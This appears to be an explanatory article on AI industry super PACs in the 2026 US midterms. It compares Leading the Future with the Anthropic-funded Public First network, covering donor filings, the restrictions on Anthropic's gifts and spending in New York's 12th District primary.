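The network then doubled its spending on Graham, to a total of $4.8 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A new committee in the network, Building the Future, supplied $2.51 million of this. The rest matches the amount spent by 26 October, so the new committee's money probably came in the final week. Transformer's tracker, updated on 1 December, showed no receipts for Building the Future up to 30 September, the latest date the committee's reports covered. South Carolinians therefore voted without a filing that named the committee's donors.

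Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", although Stan notes that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres had helped Democrats in important races.

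The AI industry's unpopularity probably hurt Graham, but so did being a Republican in 2026. Only 4 percent of the $269.9 million from No Going Back PAC, which MAGA Inc. funded, backed winners in the races called by mid-November. One lost Senate race is therefore weak evidence of how well the network chose its candidates or whether its ads worked.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told The Intercept that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". A poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio supports this. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew an AI super PAC had helped. A rival super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, commissioned the poll, so it deserves some caution. But a lack of money can't explain the network's restraint, because it finished the election with just over $20 million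 unspent.

Leading the Future's own statements suggest another reason to keep supporting candidates in safe seats. In April it pointed to its success in several primaries, and in July its spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, said that its resources would allow it to keep "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". If the aim is to have allies in Congress, spending a small amount on a candidate who is certain to win makes sense, even though it doesn't change the election result.

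That approach also produces flattering win rates. Fairshake's spokesman said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million had backed losers. Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate despite $64 million of cryptocurrency spending against him, which weakens the threat that Fairshake's method and Leading the Future's copy of it depend on.

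According to Stan, Sam Altman had also said in October, before the votes were counted, that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

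## Anthropic and the donors who favour AI safeguards

Leading the Future's main opponent is Public First. Two former members of Congress, Utah Republican Chris Stewart and Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson, founded it in November 2025. Its largest known donor is Anthropic, which gave $40 million in 2026 but says none of that money may be used to influence elections.

### Public First and its super PACs

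Public First Action, the network's 501(c)(4) nonprofit, has three allied super PACs. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. The third, Public First, passes money to the other two. It had made no independent expenditures by 2 December 2026, according to Transformer's *Public First* (2026).

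According to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight*, the network wants AI companies to tell the public more about how they manage risks. It supports export controls on AI chips and rules against the most serious dangers, such as AI-enabled biological weapons. It opposes preemption of state laws unless Congress sets a strong federal standard. Carson said in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington found a "comprehensive federal approach".

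### Anthropic's two gifts

Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million on 12 February. The recipient, a 501(c)(4), need not name its donors, so the public knows about the gift only because the company announced it.

Anthropic said that few organised efforts existed to "help mobilize people and politicians" who understood the stakes of AI, while "vast resources" had gone to groups on the other side. Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million on 21 July and argued that the case for safeguards had grown stronger. Its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities that year. The company no longer considered transparency rules, its top priority in February, to be enough. It now wanted governments to be able to verify companies' safety claims, fine those that break the rules, and slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

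Anthropic's account of how Public First Action could use the money also changed:

| Date | Where Anthropic said it | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February 2026 | First announcement | Public education, promoting safeguards and keeping America ahead in AI, with no mention of a restriction on election spending |
| April 2026 | Spokesperson's statement to Transformer | Education and policy work, but not influencing federal elections |
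| 21 July 2026 | Second announcement | Education and policy work, but not influencing any federal, state or local candidate's election, for both gifts |

In February, journalists understood Anthropic's money to be for campaigns. Birnbaum's Bloomberg story, *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, described the recipient, Public First Action, as a group backing congressional candidates. This reading was reasonable because on the same day Public First Action announced advertisements supporting Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator running for governor of Tennessee. Its Republican super PAC was to run others for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska.

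The difference between the April and July wording matters because Blackburn's race is for governor. Under the April wording, a ban on influencing federal elections, Anthropic's money could still have helped a candidate for governor, but the July wording rules that out. The spokesperson may have been loosely describing a broader ban. The gift agreement would show what the restriction covered and whether it already applied in February.

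A restricted gift can help the nonprofit's election work even if the nonprofit fully obeys the restriction. Suppose Public First Action had planned to spend $20 million from other donors on public education. Anthropic's gift could pay for that instead, freeing their money for campaigns. Spending more on education also raises the amount the nonprofit can spend on elections, since the tax rules limit election work to a share of its total spending.

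Outsiders can check how much the nonprofit passed to its super PACs, but not which donor's money it used. By 30 September 2026 it had given them at least $24.3 million. It claimed to have raised about $60 million from donors other than Anthropic by the end of June. If that is true, it could have funded the super PACs without using Anthropic's money.

### The $80 million claim

The $60 million figure comes from a larger total that Public First Action announced in June. The group said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing since its first $20 million, so the total excludes the July gift.

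The super PACs' receipts up to 30 September 2026 are much smaller. These figures come from three Transformer sources: its page on Public First, *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

| Super PAC | Total receipts | From Public First Action | From the Public First super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy | $20.74 million | $15.40 million | $4.05 million |
| Defending Our Values | $8.41 million | $7.94 million | $0.30 million |
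| Public First | $4.91 million | $1.00 million | None |
| Sum | $34.06 million | $24.34 million | $4.35 million |

Excluding transfers between super PACs, the total is $29.7 million, about four-fifths of it from the nonprofit. The super PACs had thus disclosed about 37 percent of what Public First Action had claimed three months earlier. Leading the Future's main super PAC had collected about $75 million by 30 June, according to the Washington Examiner, or 60 percent of the $125 million the network announced in January.

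At least $50 million of Public First's claimed total had not reached its super PACs by the end of September. The nonprofit may have spent it on education, advertisements or staff, or kept it in the bank. Some of it may have been pledges.

### The donors named in filings

Most of the largest individual donors to the super PACs that favour safeguards work at AI companies, and several are safety researchers. The table lists donors who gave at least $250,000. It draws on Public First's July report to the FEC, Transformer's tracker and news reports based on filings.

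| Donor | Employer | Recipients | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Public First | $1,000,000 |
| Peter Lofgren | Anthropic | Public First and Defending Our Values | $1,004,900 |
| Daniel Ziegler | Anthropic | Dream NYC | $790,000 |
| Jan Leike | Anthropic | All three Public First super PACs | $600,000 |
| Shauna Kravec | Anthropic | Public First | $500,000 |
| Michael Cohen | University of California | Public First | $500,000 |
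| Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe | OpenAI | Guardrails Alliance and Dream NYC | $400,000 |
| Nicholas Joseph | Anthropic | Public First | $250,000 |
| Kate Woolverton | Google DeepMind | Public First | $250,000 |

Amodei's gift was one twenty-fifth of what the Brockmans gave Leading the Future. Unlike his company's gifts, it came with no announced restriction.

Anthropic's employees, including Amodei, had given $5.29 million to AI-related political groups and candidates by October 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic*. The page lists Ziegler's gifts under two versions of his name, with at least $240,000 under each. The Public First network spends on both parties, but the staff's direct gifts to candidates went to Democrats, including $263,000 to Alex Bores in New York, $202,199 to Scott Wiener in San Francisco and $191,863 to Manny Rutinel in Colorado.

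*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that Democratic organisers founded partly to oppose the network funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Filings up to 30 June account for $205,000 of this, and Guardrails described the remaining gifts to WIRED. The group, which also campaigns for workers' rights, had raised $741,778 by the end of June, against a target of $15 million for the cycle.

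Most of the OpenAI employees' money came from Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who has worked on reducing AI's harms to society. He told WIRED that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. Fearn puts his total giving at $428,000 or more, including $14,000 to Wiener's campaign. That $14,000 is twice the usual $7,000 limit, so the tally may count a gift twice or include money the campaign had to return.

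Public First also received a much smaller gift of $5,000, which the filing lists under Dillon Bowen, an OpenAI employee. The Washington Examiner reported that the money came "from Anthropic rival OpenAI" itself, but the filing is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it has made no donations to super PACs.

### The primary in New York's 12th District

Both networks spent more on Alex Bores than on any other candidate. Bores, a member of New York's state assembly who once worked for Palantir, championed the state's RAISE Act with Andrew Gounardes, a state senator. The law applies only to the largest AI developers. According to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, these developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and publish a yearly account of how they assess and reduce risks. The state's attorney general can sue companies that fail to report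 or make false statements.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws. By then its sponsors had agreed to cut the fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and the maximum for later ones from $30 million to $3 million. Leading the Future accepted the weaker version but kept opposing Bores, whom it had named as a target in November. Alyssa Cass, a strategist working with his campaign, said the network wanted to show members of Congress that regulating AI would bring "complete political destruction". A spokesperson for the network called any claim that it opposed regulation "flat wrong".

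Bores was running for the Manhattan seat of Jerry Nadler, a retiring Democrat, in a district so Democratic that the primary would probably decide the winner. Leading the Future's side had already spent $1.1 million against him by 19 February, when Public First's Democratic arm put in its first $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). In early June, Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary* showed $4.2 million spent against Bores and $5.5 million spent for him.

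Spending for Bores then rose far above spending against him. Jobs and Democracy PAC increased its spending for him from $3.0 million to $15.0 million, while Leading the Future roughly doubled its spending against him. Between 8 and 11 June, four Anthropic employees and Woolverton gave the Public First super PAC $2.4 million. On 12 June, eleven days before the primary, the super PAC sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy. The nonprofit gave Jobs and Democracy much more, nearly $10 million between April and June, Axios reported. Voters could not look up who had provided the nonprofit's money.

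Published totals for the race differ mainly in which groups they include:

| Total | Against Bores | For Bores | Groups counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $21.3 million, from Sledge | $8.1 million | $13.2 million | Leading the Future and Public First |
| About $23 million, from Stan's figures | $8.1 million | About $15 million | Leading the Future and Public First |
| $27 million, from Rogelberg | $8 million | $19 million | Leading the Future and all AI super PACs supporting Bores |

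Sledge gave only the combined sum, but it matches Citation Needed's $13.2 million for Bores plus the $8.1 million against him. Stan used a higher figure for the same committee, close to Transformer's $15.03 million. The difference of about $1.8 million may arise because super PACs report late spending within 24 hours and then list it again in their regular reports. Transformer's *About This Tracker* says it processes both kinds of filing, so a tracker that matches the entries differently could reach another total.

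Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, also counted other supporters. Dream NYC, a super PAC that backed only Bores, spent about $2.5 million. You Can Push Back had spent $1.9 million by early June, and Guardrails Alliance spent nearly $300,000, according to Mission Local. Together with Transformer's figure for Jobs and Democracy, these amounts total $19.7 million, which fits Rogelberg's estimate. The headline goes too far in naming the two companies as the spenders, since OpenAI says it gave nothing to super PACs and Anthropic says its gifts could not pay for campaigning.

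The $27 million leaves out a large part of the money in the race, including $10 million that former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave to support Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly. Lasher, who won on 23 June with 39 percent of the vote, had cosponsored the RAISE Act and also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them on protecting children, jobs or the environment.

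Leading the Future had beaten the politician it wanted to punish, but another supporter of his law won the seat. Before the vote, Carson had called Lasher "very good on AI issues too" and said "We win either way", according to *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). If he was right, the $15 million his side spent could have made only a small difference to how the district's representative would vote on AI.

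Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending partly sends "a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future wanted them to expect attacks if they sponsored strict rules, while Public First wanted them to expect support. AI super PACs spent more than twice as much supporting Bores as opposing him, and he still lost, which may not reassure other politicians considering such rules. But Lasher was the favourite, and Blue Rose Research found that voters ranked AI only 29th among 39 issues, so AI advertising may not have decided the result.

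By 1 December the Public First network's super PACs had spent $26.4 million on independent expenditures, 57 percent of it for Bores. Carson told CNBC in July that the group planned to spend in 50 to 60 races. Its super PACs ultimately reported spending on 16 candidates, though the nonprofit may have run issue ads in other races.

### Undisclosed money and self-interest

Public First asks AI companies for more transparency than it provides about its own donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* made this criticism in spring 2026, when Public First had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs from unnamed donors other than Anthropic. By the end of September, the total was at least $24.3 million, if Anthropic's restriction held. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit with undisclosed donors, but its main super PAC had received almost all its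 money from donors it named.

Public First Action declined to discuss its donors with Transformer. Michael Cohen, who had given to the super PAC under his own name, said that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard". Carson later told Brown and colleagues that the enterprise had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave anything, and told CNBC that its donors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X. These statements do not let voters check whether a particular donor has a financial interest in the rules that Public First supports.

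Transformer also reported that a government accountability group said Dream NYC's ties to Bores's campaign were close enough to raise the possibility of illegal coordination.

Opponents see Public First as a vehicle for Anthropic. Leading the Future's Josh Vlasto said that Anthropic, its investors and "the dark-money groups it funds" had spent millions on Bores. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged $3.5 million to help Bores and said he was responding to "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates" who wanted regulation.

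Carson rejected the idea that his group was Anthropic's tool, describing the contest as "two philosophical movements fighting it out". By the network's figures, Anthropic had supplied at most a quarter of its money by the end of June. The July gift would have raised the company's share to as much as 40 percent. Anthropic's employees supplied about 11 percent of the super PACs' receipts up to 30 September. Nobody outside the nonprofit can check its total.

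Citation Needed reports another criticism, that Anthropic promotes policies that would help its own business. Anthropic denied this in its February announcement, arguing that effective regulation means "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency rules should cover only developers of the most powerful models and exempt smaller firms.

That answer is fairly convincing for the RAISE Act, which puts duties on Anthropic and spares most start-ups, though Anthropic could still gain if compliance were more expensive for its competitors. Its other requests fit its commercial interests more closely. In July it called for tighter controls on advanced chips and for action against "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. Both measures could serve national security, as Anthropic argues, but they would also hold back its foreign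 competitors.
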